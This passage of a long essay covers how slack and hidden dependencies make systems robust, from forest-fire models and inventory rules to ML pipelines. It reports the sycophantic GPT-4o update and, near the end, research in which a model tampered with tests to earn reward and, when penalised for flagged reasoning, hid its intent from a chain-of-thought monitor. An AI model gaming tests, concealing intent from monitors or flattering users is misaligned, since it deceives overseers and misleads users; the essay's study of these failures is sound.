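In the model, every link between firms stays fixed for a time after a shock. Elliott and colleagues cite evidence that real firms take several quarters to adjust, close to the 330 days that Nexperia's Chinese arm needed. But the firms that helped Aisin formed new links within a week.

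## How much slack is worth its cost

Toyota could have cheaply kept more of one brake valve in stock, but doing the same for every part would have been expensive. The right amount of stock is somewhere in between, and one can calculate it under simple assumptions.

### A forest with firebreaks

In *Highly Optimized Tolerance*, Carlson and Doyle study the problem with a model forest, a square grid in which each cell holds one tree or none. A spark lands in one cell. If the cell holds a tree, the tree burns and the fire spreads to every tree connected to it through neighbouring cells. The forester plants to maximize the average number of trees left after the spark. An empty cell is slack because it produces no timber but may stop a fire.

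A single row of 99 cells is enough to show why some slack pays and too much doesn't. Suppose that the spark is equally likely to land in any cell and that the forester spaces the empty cells evenly, as firebreaks:

| Firebreaks | Trees planted | Trees burnt, on average | Trees left, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99 | 99 | 0 |
| 1 | 98 | 48.5 | 49.5 |
| 4 | 95 | 18.2 | 76.8 |
| 9 | 90 | 8.2 | 81.8 |
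| 19 | 80 | 3.2 | 76.8 |
| 49 | 50 | 0.5 | 49.5 |

Nine firebreaks give the best result. Four or nineteen would each leave the forester only five trees short of it, so the forester can miss the best number by a lot and lose little.

On the full grid, Carlson and Doyle start with bare ground and add one tree at a time, always in the cell where it raises the expected yield most. Firebreaks appear without being programmed in, because a tree in certain cells would join two groups of trees, and the extra losses to fire would outweigh the one tree gained. On a 32 by 32 grid, trees still stand in more than 90% of the cells after an average spark. Random planting does far worse, because once trees fill more than about 59% of a large grid, many of them form one connected group that can burn in a single fire.

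The firebreaks cluster where sparks are common, while places that rarely burn get very large unbroken patches of trees. *Optimal design, robustness, and risk aversion* (Newman, Girvan and Farmer, 2002) solves a version of the model mathematically and finds that the best patches are a quarter of the size where sparks are eight times as likely.

Carlson and Doyle call the result *highly optimized tolerance*. The forest resists the fires the forester planned for but is vulnerable to others. A single tree growing in a firebreak lets fire spread to the next patch. If sparks start to land evenly across the forest instead of in the usual places, large fires become more common than small ones. Carlson and Doyle mention Ariane 5 as a real example of this vulnerability. A common remedy is to accept less than the maximum yield by planting fewer trees.

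Newman and colleagues argue that maximizing the average yield is a poor goal even if the firebreaks are perfect and the sparks never change. In their model, each time the size threshold doubles, fires at least that large become only about 2.8 times as rare, so ruinous fires are not rare enough to ignore. They therefore have the forester count one large loss as worse than several small losses of the same total size. On a grid of 128 by 128 cells, this lowers the average yield from 90.4% to 90.0% or 88.8%, depending on how cautious the forester is, and eliminates fires that destroy everything. They warn that caution could reduce the yield more in other models.

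None of this describes real forests. Carlson and Doyle call their model "at best remotely connected with forest management", and Newman and colleagues note that real forest fire sizes follow a quite different curve, with relatively more large fires.

### When every plot has its own owner

Now suppose that each of the 99 cells belongs to a different person, who cares only about their own tree. In the best arrangement, the owner of a firebreak has no tree. If she plants one, it survives unless the spark lands in the 19-tree block she has just created, so she gains 0.81 trees on average. But the nine trees on each side of hers are now more likely to burn, and their owners together lose an average of 1.82 trees, so the forest has a net loss of about one tree.

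The other firebreak owners have the same kind of incentive to plant, until only one firebreak is left. Its owner gains nothing by planting, because a tree there would always burn. By then the row yields at most 49.5 trees, and it yields none if that owner plants anyway.

In *Noncooperatively Optimized Tolerance*, Vorobeychik, Mayo and colleagues (2011) simulated the same conflict on a grid of 16,384 cells split among 1 to 16,384 owners. When planting was free, total yield fell only a little with up to about a hundred owners but was close to zero with 4,096.

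Unexpectedly, owners of medium-sized plots left more land empty than a single forester would have, because each built firebreaks to keep out the neighbours' fires. These firebreaks were poorly placed for where lightning actually struck. But they were spread more evenly than the single forester's, so the divided forest coped better when Vorobeychik and colleagues changed where the lightning struck.

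Separate optimization can therefore create slack as well as remove it. Owners will keep firebreaks when they have a lot to lose themselves, but not when the firebreaks mostly protect other people. Fining owners for each tree was only a partial remedy. A small fine helped a great deal when every cell had its own owner, but with few owners, fines did little good and sometimes lowered the yield.

### A trade-off that is a theorem

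How much timber the forester has to give up for safety varies from case to case. In control engineering, one trade-off is unavoidable for a class of systems.

A car's cruise control measures speed and adjusts the engine to cancel disturbances such as hills and gusts of wind. Some disturbances change slowly and others quickly. At each frequency *ω*, the sensitivity |*S*(*ω*)| is the factor by which the control system multiplies the effect of a disturbance. A sensitivity of 0.1 means that a tenth of the effect remains, and a sensitivity of 2 means that the control system has doubled it. Bode's sensitivity integral states that

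∫₀^∞ ln |*S*(*ω*)| d*ω* = 0

The logarithm is negative where the system reduces disturbances and positive where it amplifies them, so the two areas have to cancel. Engineers call this the waterbed effect (Emami-Naeini and de Roover, 2019, *Bode's Sensitivity Integral Constraints*).

Suppose an engineer cuts disturbances to a tenth of their size over a band of frequencies 10 units wide. That contributes 10 × ln 0.1, or about −23, to the integral. If the system can spread the compensating amplification over another 100 units, disturbances there grow by only 26%. If it has only 10 units available, they grow tenfold, which also brings the system closer to instability. Usable bandwidth is therefore a form of slack, though it is costly.

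The theorem has strict conditions:

- The system is linear, so that doubling a disturbance doubles its effect.
- Its behaviour doesn't change over time.
- It is stable both with and without the feedback.
- Its response falls off quickly enough at high frequencies. In technical terms, it has at least two more poles than zeros.

If the system is unstable without feedback, the integral is positive, so amplification must outweigh reduction. With a slower fall-off, reduction can outweigh amplification. Emami-Naeini and de Roover give an example with only one more pole than zeros, in which the integral is −π/2. *Frequency Domain Properties and Fundamental Limits of Buffer-Feedback Regulation in Biochemical Systems* (2018) finds that chemical buffering, which holds part of a substance in reserve in another form, also lowers the integral, so this kind of slack eases the trade-off itself.

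Bode's integral relates a system's performance at some frequencies to its performance at others. It doesn't include money or output, so it doesn't prove that making a system safer must make it less efficient. The waterbed effect is only an analogy for organisations and AI pipelines, because they are nonlinear and constantly changing, and it isn't clear what their sensitivity function would be.

### Systems that can gain on both counts

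Even when a trade-off is genuine, improving one thing requires giving up another only once there is no waste left to remove. If the forester with 99 cells put all nine firebreaks side by side at one end, the 90 trees would form a single block, and only 8.2 would survive on average. Spacing the same firebreaks evenly raises that to 81.8 with the same number of trees planted. The forest with bunched firebreaks is far from the *frontier*, the set of designs that can't improve in one respect without getting worse in another.

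American road networks may not be at the frontier either. Ganin, Kitsak and colleagues (2017), in *Resilience and efficiency in transportation networks*, modelled commuter traffic in 40 US urban areas and then slowed a random 5% of the roads to 1 km per hour. Delays rose by 9.5% in Los Angeles and by 56% in San Francisco, although the two cities have similar delays on a normal day. Traffic in Virginia Beach normally flows well but becomes congested under mild stress. Ganin and colleagues conclude that a city's resilience is independent of its everyday efficiency.

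This is good evidence against the idea that efficient systems are always fragile. It is weaker evidence that any particular city could improve without giving something up, because planners can't change its coastline. The model is also rough. In the 20 cities that Ganin and colleagues set aside to test it, the correlation between predicted and observed delays was 0.63.

The more thoroughly teams have tuned their components, the less likely it is that anyone can still add safety without giving something up, because optimization uses up the improvements that require no trade-off. Managers should still look for waste before they give something up for slack.

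### The buffer rule

At the frontier, somebody has to decide how much slack to buy. The standard rule comes from the problem of a newspaper seller who has to order copies before knowing how many people will want one. Each copy too few costs *b*, and each copy too many costs *h*. Let *F* be the probability that demand doesn't exceed the stock. One more copy then saves *b* with probability 1 − *F* and costs *h* with probability *F*. It is worth adding as long as *b*(1 − *F*) is greater than *hF*, so the seller should stop when

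*F* = *b* / (*b* + *h*)

A component with a shortage cost of 4 per unit and a holding cost of 1 per unit should hold enough stock to cover 80% of cases. If each missing unit also causes a loss of 95 in another component, the full shortage cost is 99, and the first component should hold enough to cover 99% of cases.

Suppose that demand averages 100 units a day and follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 20. The average daily costs are then:

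| Cases covered | Stock | Component's own cost | Loss elsewhere | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 117 | 28 | 212 | 240 |
| 99% | 147 | 47 | 6 | 53 |

The component's manager has no local reason to keep the 30 units between the two levels. Removing them saves 19 a day and appears to cut waste, but it raises losses elsewhere by 206 a day.

### Rare demands and losses without a price

The rule requires the probability of extreme demand, which is usually what people know least about. In 1958 Herbert Scarf worked out how much to stock if only the mean and the standard deviation are known and the aim is to do as well as possible in the worst case. Das, Dhara and Natarajan (2018), in *On the heavy-tail behavior of the distributionally robust newsvendor*, give his formula, where *F* is again *b*/(*b* + *h*):

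stock = mean + (standard deviation / 2) × (2*F* − 1) / √(*F*(1 − *F*))

At 80% this gives 115 units, almost the same as the 117 for a normal distribution, but at 99% it gives 198 instead of 147. The likelihood of extreme demand therefore has much more effect on the right amount for the whole system than on the amount that is best for a component when only its own costs are counted.

Critics find Scarf's rule too cautious because it guards against an unrealistic worst case, a distribution with only two possible values. Das and colleagues reply that the rule's stock level is also optimal for a heavy-tailed distribution, in which extreme values are much more common than in a normal distribution. In their numerical tests of high coverage levels, when even a small amount of heavy-tailed demand was mixed into an ordinary distribution, the rule's stock level did better than the level chosen for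 the ordinary distribution alone.

Greater uncertainty can call for less stock. *Distribution-free expectation operators for robust pricing and stocking with heavy-tailed demand* (2024) finds that as the possible tails of demand get heavier, the stock level that performs best in the worst case eventually falls back towards average demand. Presumably no affordable stock would cover such extremes, so the money would be better spent elsewhere, for example on a safe way to refuse work.

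Some losses, such as a death, have no agreed price. If demand is known to follow a normal distribution, people who disagree tenfold about the value of avoiding harm can still nearly agree on a buffer. Raising the loss elsewhere from 95 to 995 moves the target to 99.9% but the stock only from 147 to 162. If they don't know the distribution and use Scarf's rule, the same change moves the stock from 198 to 416. They can also skip the price and choose the level directly, as engineers do with a margin budget, a reserve that each component must leave unused. If the reliance is undeclared, though, nobody counts the loss elsewhere, and the component's target stays at 80%.

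### Who should pay?

In the example, the other component could pay for all 30 extra units and still be much better off. Real firms often fail to make this bargain. *Are Supply Networks Efficiently Resilient?* (Capponi, Du and Stiglitz, 2024) gives one reason. When a supplier builds plenty of capacity, some of the benefit goes to its customers through lower prices, whereas a supplier that runs short can charge more. In the paper's model, suppliers therefore build too little capacity even when there is no risk of a rare disaster.

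Grossman, Helpman and Lhuillier (2023) show that firms may also invest too much in resilience if customers become more sensitive to price as prices rise. *The Law and Economics of Resilience* (2026) attributes overinvestment more generally to firms hoping to profit from a crisis that stops their rivals, while ignoring what the rivals lose. The article argues that firms more often invest too little, but acknowledges that there is no good estimate of the shortfall.

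Some of the most detailed evidence comes from generic injectable drugs, which US hospitals frequently can't get. In *Resilience of Global Supply Chains and Generic Drug Shortages*, Galdin (2024) used customs records and confidential regulatory data to trace where each drug was made. Drugs made in Asia were 56% more likely to run short than those made in the United States, even though she estimates that Asian plants hold larger buffers. Asian plants also lose more of their supply when something goes wrong, so the size of a buffer is a poor guide to reliability unless one also knows how large a loss it has to cover.

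Buyers chose suppliers mainly on price and gave reliability almost no weight, perhaps because they couldn't easily check it. In Galdin's model, enforcing penalties for failure to supply would raise patients' access to these drugs by 30% to 48%. Prices would rise too, but consumers would still be better off. Tax breaks for moving production back to the United States would improve consumer welfare by only 1% or 2%.

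### The cost of too much

Capponi and colleagues stress that too much capacity can be as inefficient as too little, and that even an ideal planner wouldn't prepare for everything. Money spent on idle reserves can't be spent on inspections or repairs. An empty hospital bed absorbs delays, but nobody is being treated in it. Slack can even make a system less safe, since extra stock hides defects and people who trust a backup may take less care.

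Rules require many American electricity suppliers to pay for slack, in the form of reserve capacity beyond what the ordinary market provides. *The Law and Economics of Resilience* reports that these schemes tend to buy more than the grid turns out to need, because demand is hard to forecast years ahead. Even so, the plants they pay for can't always deliver power when it's needed.

The example with 147 units assumes that another component depends on the stock. In that case, holding 30 units too many adds about 24 a day to the total cost, while holding 30 too few adds 187, so it seems better to hold too many. Now suppose a firm has many such components, doesn't know which ones matter to others, and raises them all from 80% to 99%. It pays 19 a day for each component and saves 206 a day for each one that matters. If fewer than about one in eleven matters, the firm would do better to leave them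 all at 80%. If it could find out which ones matter, it could raise only those.

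## When improving one part of an AI system makes the whole worse

Finding out which components others depend on is especially hard in machine learning. A programmer who writes a sorting routine can state what it does, so that others can build on it. Engineers turn to machine learning when nobody can write such a statement. For example, no one can define in code what a pedestrian looks like, so engineers train a model on examples. The components that use the model's output then adapt to whatever it does, including its mistakes. Trained models therefore almost automatically meet one of the four conditions in the 160 ms service, that nothing guarantees the property other components depend on.

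### Entangled models

In *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems*, Sculley, Holt and colleagues (2015) drew on their experience at Google to describe a problem they call *entanglement*. A model that combines many inputs weighs each one against the others, so changing one input can alter how much weight the rest should get. They summarize this as "Changing Anything Changes Everything".

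Entanglement can make an improvement harmful. Suppose a model's predicted delivery times for rural addresses are 10 minutes too short. Another team, which can't change that model, trains a second one that adds 10 minutes. If the first team later reduces the shortfall to 2 minutes, the second model's predictions become 8 minutes too long. Sculley and colleagues call a chain of such models a *correction cascade*, and warn that it can reach a deadlock in which improving any one model makes the system worse.

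The first team could warn the second if it knew the second was using its model's predictions. But companies often write predictions to files or logs, and other teams may start using them without telling anyone. Sculley and colleagues call these users *undeclared consumers*. Hyrum's law predicts that they will exist, but they are harder to notice in machine learning systems than in ordinary software. A program that relies on the order of items may crash when the order changes, whereas a model whose input has shifted usually keeps running but makes worse predictions.

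Sculley and colleagues also imagine a company that introduces new product numbers but leaves the old ones in its model as an extra input. A year later, somebody deletes the code that fills in the old numbers because they seem unnecessary, but the model is still using them for some products.

In the delivery example, the second team could retrain its model, which would learn to add 2 minutes instead of 10. If retraining always worked, entanglement would be inconvenient but not very dangerous.

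### Improvements that retraining doesn't rescue

In *Fixes That Fail*, Wu, Guo and colleagues (2021) showed that making one model more accurate can make a later model in the pipeline less accurate, even after engineers retrain the later model on the new output. They call such a change a *self-defeating improvement*.

They explain this by splitting up the error of the later, or downstream, model. Let *L* be its average error, and consider four values of *L*:

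- *L*(trained) is the error of the model that training actually produced.
- *L*(permitted) is the lowest error that any model of the permitted type could reach with the same upstream output.
- *L*(any) is the lowest error that a model of any type could reach with that output.
- *L*(ideal) is the lowest error possible with the best upstream output.

The downstream model's avoidable error is then the sum of three gaps:

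*L*(trained) − *L*(ideal) = [*L*(any) − *L*(ideal)] + [*L*(permitted) − *L*(any)] + [*L*(trained) − *L*(permitted)]

The brackets are, in order, the *upstream error*, the *downstream approximation error* and the *downstream estimation error*. A self-defeating improvement must increase at least one of them.

Upstream error rises when the upstream model's new output no longer contains information the downstream model needs. For example, an image model may get better at telling cats from dogs by treating all dogs alike, but its output then gives a downstream model less information for identifying breeds.

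Approximation error rises when the downstream model is too simple to use the improved upstream output. Suppose an upstream model estimates the temperatures of 100 engines, and a downstream model selects which ones to stop. Eighty engines are in the safe range of 60 to 90 degrees, ten are too cold and ten are too hot. The upstream model has a flaw that gives the cold engines readings above 90 degrees. The downstream model can use only a single threshold, so it stops every engine with a reading above 90 and gets all 100 right. Fixing the flaw removes all ten of the upstream model's mistakes, but the unsafe engines' readings now lie on both sides of the safe range, so even the best single threshold gets ten engines wrong.

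Engineers could give the downstream model two thresholds, but it would have to learn both from examples, which is a source of estimation error. Suppose it trains on six engines chosen at random. With the flawed temperatures, the sample must include at least one unsafe engine, and 26% of the time it includes none. With the correct temperatures, the sample must include both a cold engine and a hot one, and 80% of the time at least one kind is missing.

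When there are two upstream models, the upstream error also includes what Wu and colleagues call *upstream compatibility error*. Suppose one filter catches 50 of 100 harmful messages and another catches 70, including 25 that the first also catches. Together they catch 95. A new version of the weaker filter catches the same 70 messages as the other filter. It is better than the old version, but the pair now misses 30 messages instead of 5. Retraining the component that combines their verdicts can't help, because neither filter reacts to those 30. The slack was the difference between the filters, which testing either one alone would not measure.

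### Better distances, worse detection

Wu and colleagues found self-defeating improvements in a system like one a self-driving car might use. An object appears in slightly different places in the images from two side-by-side cameras, and this shift, called the *disparity*, is larger for nearer objects. An upstream model estimates the disparity at each point, a fixed formula turns the estimates into a three-dimensional map, and downstream models use the map to detect cars and pedestrians.

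The researchers trained the upstream model in two ways. The old version minimized errors in distance, and the new version minimized errors in disparity. They judged both by average disparity error, which fell from 1.28 to 1.21. They tried two designs of detector, Point-RCNN and Frustum PointNet, with these scores for three-dimensional detection, where higher is better:

| Detector | Old upstream model | New upstream model | Perfect disparities |
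|---|---|---|---|
| Cars, Point-RCNN | 39.9 | 38.8 | 68.1 |
| Cars, Frustum PointNet | 33.6 | 32.8 | 55.5 |
| Pedestrians, Point-RCNN | 34.4 | 27.6 | 55.2 |
| Pedestrians, Frustum PointNet | 43.0 | 43.1 | 62.2 |

The last column shows that better disparities can help a lot, but the new model's disparities were better only on average. Its error fell from 1.32 to 1.21 within 20 metres but rose from about 1.1 to 1.2 beyond that. Judging from these figures, nearby points carried about four-fifths of the weight in the average, so the gain at short range outweighed the loss farther away.

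Most cars are further away, where a small error in disparity causes a larger error in distance, because distance is a constant divided by disparity. If the constant is 400, an object 10 metres away has a disparity of 40, and an error of one unit can change its estimated distance by about 26 centimetres. An object 80 metres away has a disparity of 5, and the same error can change the estimate by 20 metres. The car detectors relied on accuracy at long range, which counted for little in the metric used to evaluate the upstream model.

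The pedestrian result is more surprising, because Wu and colleagues tested only pedestrians within 20 metres, where the new disparities were better. They think the detector had trouble learning what a pedestrian looks like because its training also included distant pedestrians, whose shapes had become noisier. When they trained it only on nearby pedestrians, the new upstream model improved both detector designs. But Point-RCNN then scored 34.2, about the same as before they changed the upstream model and the training.

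Random variation in training might explain the losses for cars, which are only about one point. The loss of nearly seven points for pedestrians is harder to explain that way.

A new model can also cause trouble by making different mistakes. If it gets 93 cases in 100 right instead of 90, it may have fixed eight old errors and introduced five new ones, in cases where other programs relied on it to be right. *An Empirical Analysis of Backward Compatibility in Machine Learning Systems* finds that new errors can appear even when engineers retrain a model on the same kind of data, because training is partly random.

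### A better writer can weaken the check

In the 160 ms service, the better writing model left less time for checking. A better writing model can also weaken a check that has enough time. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (*Variation in Verification*, 2025) had 15 language models solve problems and judge one another's solutions without seeing the right answers. In mathematics, the model Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong solutions from the fairly weak Llama-3.1-8B, but only 17% of those from the stronger Qwen3-32B.

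Weak models often contradict themselves or make obvious slips. Strong models are more likely to make one early mistake and reason consistently from it, so the flawed solution looks sound. The checker had relied on errors in the other model's solutions being easy to see, and no specification would include that requirement.

A stronger model also makes fewer errors, so users may still be better off. The checker lets through 32% of the weak model's wrong answers and 83% of the strong model's, so fewer wrong answers reach users only if the strong model makes less than about 39% as many errors as the weak one (32/83). If the weak model is wrong 40 times in 100 and the strong one 20 times, about 13 of the weak model's wrong answers get through, compared with 17 of the strong model's. This calculation assumes that the checker's rates apply to all problems, but Zhou and colleagues measured them only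 on problems that every model sometimes got wrong.

### Chains and teams of language models

Some AI services pass work through a chain of language models, each of which sees only what the previous one wrote. Suppose Anna has 12 apples, twice as many as Ben, and the question is how many they have together. If the first model passes on only the numbers 12 and 2, the next may double the 12 instead of halving it and answer 36 instead of 18.

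*The Decomposition Tax* (Bu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) measured such losses in 21 open models. In the worst case, Gemma 3 12B solved 79.5% of a set of mathematics problems when it answered in one step, but 15.0% when the work was split into four stages that each saw only the previous stage's output. It solved 55.5% when every stage could also see the original problem. In a three-stage version, the later stages needed to know how the quantities in a problem were related. Telling the first stage to pass on the quantities and "every relationship stated between them" cut the loss from 36.5 percentage points to 7.0.

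Giving a stage more information can make the result worse. In a pipeline that lost information between its second and third stages, showing the original problem to the third stage raised Gemma 3's score by 23.5 points, but showing it to the second stage lowered the score by 2.5. The change to the second stage lowered the scores of all seven models that Bu and colleagues tested on these problems, but of only three of seven on another set. These pipelines were flawed from the start, so they are better evidence that components silently rely on each other than that optimization removes something that used to work.

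In *TeamTR*, Xie, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained three language models that take turns adding to a shared text, then replaced the smallest, which had 1.5 billion parameters, with a newer model of 8 billion. The team's score on competition mathematics immediately fell by 18%, presumably because the other two models had learned to work with the old model's messages. The drop largely disappeared when the researchers first trained the new model to stay close to the old one's behaviour on 500 sample texts, and that team finished well ahead of the team in which the model was swapped directly.

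The same mismatch can build up during training. If engineers update the models one at a time using conversations recorded before the first update, the second model learns from records that are out of date by one change, the third from records out of date by two, and so on. In the bound that Xie and colleagues prove, the penalty for *n* models grows like 1 + 2 + … + *n*, which is 36 for eight models. With fresh conversations before each update, it is 8. Teams of eight small models reached 58.7% accuracy with old records, compared with 87.9% with fresh records and a limit on how much each update could change a model. For a team of three, the better method used about 11% more text.

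A more direct test of whether components generally adapt to each other's faults had mixed results. Yoon and Kim (2026), in *Diagnosis Is Not Prescription*, built customer-service agents with four steps: rewriting the request, planning, choosing a tool and replying. When they replaced the output of each step in turn with a correct one, they found that the choice of tool contributed most to failures. Yet adding five corrected examples to the instructions for that step made two of three agents worse and hardly affected the third.

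Yoon and Kim suggest that the later step had adapted to the usual wrong choices, but one of their own results counts against this. When they fed in the correct choice of tool directly, both agents they tested improved greatly, which should not happen if the later step relied on the mistakes. Rewriting the instructions or using a stronger model for the step made little difference either way. The problem seems to come from the corrected examples, not from giving the later step correct choices.

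### Rewarding each part for the result of the whole

If separate targets cause the problem, engineers could derive each component's target from the result of the whole system. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) show why this might be necessary in *Aligning Compound AI Systems via System-level DPO*. A user asked GPT-4 for three pictures of a cat getting angrier. GPT-4 wrote three suitable descriptions, and the image generator DALL-E drew each one accurately, but the cats did not look progressively angrier. A test of either model alone would have found nothing wrong. Wang and colleagues therefore train both models together on pairs of complete results, so that each model learns from which set of pictures is better.

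Wu, Sarthi and colleagues (2025), in *Optimas*, keep the components separate but give each a local reward that predicts the final result:

1. They run the system up to one component and let it produce two different outputs.
2. They run the rest of the system several times from each output and note which leads to better final results on average.
3. They train a scoring model to prefer that output, and use its score as the component's reward.
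4. They improve the component against this reward, but keep the change only if the whole system does better on a small set of test cases.
5. They update the scoring models with a little new data, because the change may have altered what the other components need.

The method improved all five systems tested, beating the best rival method on each by 11.92% on average. Some rivals made systems worse. TextGrad, which rewrites instructions in response to written criticism, lowered a question-answering system's score from 33.8 to 24.9. The scoring models also picked the output that led to the better final result 78% of the time. GPT-4o, judging the same outputs, was right 50% of the time, no better than chance. How good an output looks on its own is apparently a poor guide to how it affects the rest of the system.

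The method is guaranteed to reach only a point where no change to a single component would help, so the system might still improve if two components changed together. It also protects only what the final score measures. In the question-answering system, the scoring model learned to rate short answers higher because they got higher final scores. If a developer relied on a readable chain of thought, the method would not protect its readability unless readability affected the final score.

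### GPT-4o and the missing test for flattery

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, and made it noticeably more *sycophantic*, meaning excessively flattering or agreeable. It flattered users, and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how this happened.

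OpenAI trains its models with several reward signals, for qualities such as correctness, helpfulness and safety. It often tests many small changes separately and then combines them into one model. This update included changes to the use of feedback, memory and newer data, and one of them added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". It called this an early assessment and gave no figures for the effect of each change.

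Changes that are harmless individually can do harm together. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the main signal scores a candid answer 2 points above a flattering one. Three changes each move 15% of the total weight from the main signal to signals that score the flattering answer 3 points higher. With one change, the candid answer still leads by 1.25 points (0.85 × 2 − 0.15 × 3). With all three, it trails by 0.25 (0.55 × 2 − 0.45 × 3). Each change uses up part of the same margin, much as the four suppliers did by making their parts slightly long.

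Unlike the writing team in the 160 ms service, OpenAI did test the combined result. The automated test results looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model liked it. The safety tests that could block a launch mostly concerned malicious users. OpenAI's research on emotional reliance was not yet part of the launch process, and no launch test measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI launched it because users had responded well. The users' approval was weak evidence, since the new reward had trained the model to win it. OpenAI later called the launch the wrong decision.

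The rollout finished on Friday 25 April. By Sunday OpenAI could see something was wrong, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. It has since promised to test for sycophancy before launches, to let behaviour problems block a launch even when the figures look good, and to give more weight to what expert testers notice. It also plans to let volunteers try some models early.

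### Three changes to Claude Code

In March and April 2026, users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, complained that it had become worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three changes:

| Change | Purpose | Introduced | Reversed or fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower default effort | Shorter waits | 4 March | 7 April |
| Deleting old reasoning from idle sessions | Faster, cheaper restarts | 26 March | 10 April |
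| Limits on the length of messages | Less text | 16 April | 20 April |

The effort setting controls how long the model thinks. At high effort it sometimes thought for so long that the program appeared to have frozen, so Anthropic made medium effort the default. In its tests, medium effort had slightly lowered quality and made waits much shorter. Users could switch back, but most kept the default even after Anthropic made the setting easier to find. Anthropic made high effort the default again when users said they would rather have the higher quality.

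The second change was meant to save money by deleting some of the model's earlier reasoning, which Claude Code normally keeps available to the model as a record of why it made each edit. If a user left a session idle for more than an hour, the program was supposed to delete the old reasoning once, but a bug made it continue deleting reasoning at every later step. The model kept working with less and less record of the reasons for its actions. The deletions also prevented the program from reusing stored text, which made those sessions more expensive and, Anthropic believes, caused some users to reach their usage limits sooner.

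The bug got past human and automated code reviews, several kinds of automated test, and Anthropic's own use of the product. It appeared only in sessions that had been idle, and two unrelated experiments made it harder to reproduce. One of them, a change to how the program displayed reasoning, hid the bug in most command-line sessions. Finding the cause took more than a week. When Anthropic later ran its automated reviewer on the faulty code, along with the other code needed to understand it, Claude Opus 4.7 found the bug but the older Opus 4.6 did not.

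The third change was an instruction to write at most 25 words between actions and at most 100 words in a final answer, unless the task needed more. Several weeks of testing showed no loss. During the investigation, engineers removed lines from the instructions one at a time and ran a wider set of tests, one of which showed a 3% drop.

The three changes affected different users at different times, so the product seemed to get worse erratically. Cloudflare's gradual permission change had misled its engineers in a similar way. In response, Anthropic has had more of its staff use the public version. It will test every change to Claude Code's standing instructions more broadly, on each model separately, and will gradually introduce any change that might reduce quality, with a longer trial period.

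### Which changes fit the pattern?

The four conditions separate these cases fairly well:

| Change | Something depends on the property | Nothing promises it | The objective omits it | No test covers it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o rewards | yes | yes | largely | yes |
| Claude Code effort | yes | yes | no | no |
| Claude Code reasoning | yes | no | no | yes |
| Claude Code length limits | yes | yes | partly | yes, at first |

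The effort setting was a known trade-off. Anthropic measured the loss of quality and told users about the change, but misjudged what they would prefer. The reasoning was deleted because of a bug in the program, which was designed to keep later reasoning. Engineers changed that code to save money, but a bug in any other change could have done the same damage.

GPT-4o fits this pattern best. OpenAI's published guidelines discouraged sycophancy, but nothing required the main reward signal to keep enough influence to prevent it. Anthropic's length limits are the next best fit. Its model's coding depended on text that looked unnecessary, and the first tests missed the connection. Anthropic knew that longer output made the model better at hard problems, so the reliance was only partly unrecognized, but it didn't know how much these particular limits would reduce quality.

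Only the GPT-4o update clearly involved safety slack, because a model that encourages impulsive decisions can harm people. Anthropic reports worse code and wasted usage but no accident. Its users complained about the decline, whereas people who received flattering answers were more likely to press thumbs-up.

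## Properties of AI models that safety work relies on

When Anthropic limited the length of Claude's messages, the model's coding got slightly worse, because some of the seemingly unnecessary text had been helping it work. Safety researchers depend on this kind of text because they can read it. Developers let models write out a chain of thought because it improved the answers, and researchers only later started using it for supervision.

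A useful by-product like this is easy to lose, because no team has it as a target.

### Why chains of thought are informative

A language model writes one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time. To choose each token, an ordinary model passes information once through a fixed number of layers of computation. If a problem needs more steps in a row than the layers can provide, the model has to write down an intermediate result and read it back. Asked for 17 × 24 − 38, it might write 408 and then subtract 38 to get 370. The 408 serves as working memory, so a person who reads it sees a value that the next step uses.

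Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, give two reasons to expect a model's written reasoning to be informative. The model has to reason in writing on hard enough problems, which they call *necessity*, and it tends to do so even on easier ones, which they call *propensity*. The group, which includes researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, agreed that reading this reasoning is a promising way to catch misbehaviour, but that it misses some and may not last.

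*Monitorability* is how much a reader of a model's chain of thought can learn about what the model is doing and why. The *Technical primer* (2026) from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) uses the word more broadly, to include what an observer can learn from the model's actions, outputs and other evidence.

The readability of a model's reasoning is slack, because a private shorthand would work just as well for the model's task. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) treats readable reasoning as something developers can get without extra effort when they train a model on problems whose answers a computer can check. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) similarly attributes it to luck.

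A readable chain of thought is valuable because it helps monitors catch cheating. OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) describes an experiment in which a model was given partly written programs and told to make all the tests pass. The model could do this honestly or by tampering with the tests. Tampering is a case of *reward hacking*, which means earning a high score in a way the designers didn't intend. A second model, GPT-4o, monitored the first. It caught hardly any cheating when it saw only the model's actions, and far more when it could read the chain of thought. The model often wrote outright there that it was going to hack the task.

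The advantage probably grows with the size of the task. A reviewer may miss one deliberate fault in 10,000 lines of code but can easily find a sentence that describes it.

### What happens when training grades the reasoning

OpenAI tried to train a model not to have bad intentions by lowering its reward whenever a monitor spotted them in its chain of thought. The model then completed more tasks honestly and cheated less often. But the monitor missed almost all of the remaining cheating because the reasoning no longer revealed the intent.

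A developer who watched only the number of flagged cases would have thought the problem was nearly solved, which is an example of Goodhart's law in the narrow sense. The experiment somewhat overstates the danger because its monitor checked only the reasoning, not the actions. A monitor that checked both would have caught some of the tampering.

Google found a similar effect in a small training run that was not part of any released model. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the figures from the safety document for Gemini 4 Argon. The share of reward hacks with no mention in the reasoning rose from 11.2% at the start of the run to 36.4% at the end. Signs of hacking in the solutions rose by 26%, while words related to hacking became 61% rarer. In a comparable run where the training had no access to the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant.

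If the number of hacks rose in line with the signs of hacking, then for every 100 hacks at the start the run produced:

| | Start | End |
|---|---|---|
| Hacks mentioned in the reasoning | 89 | 80 |
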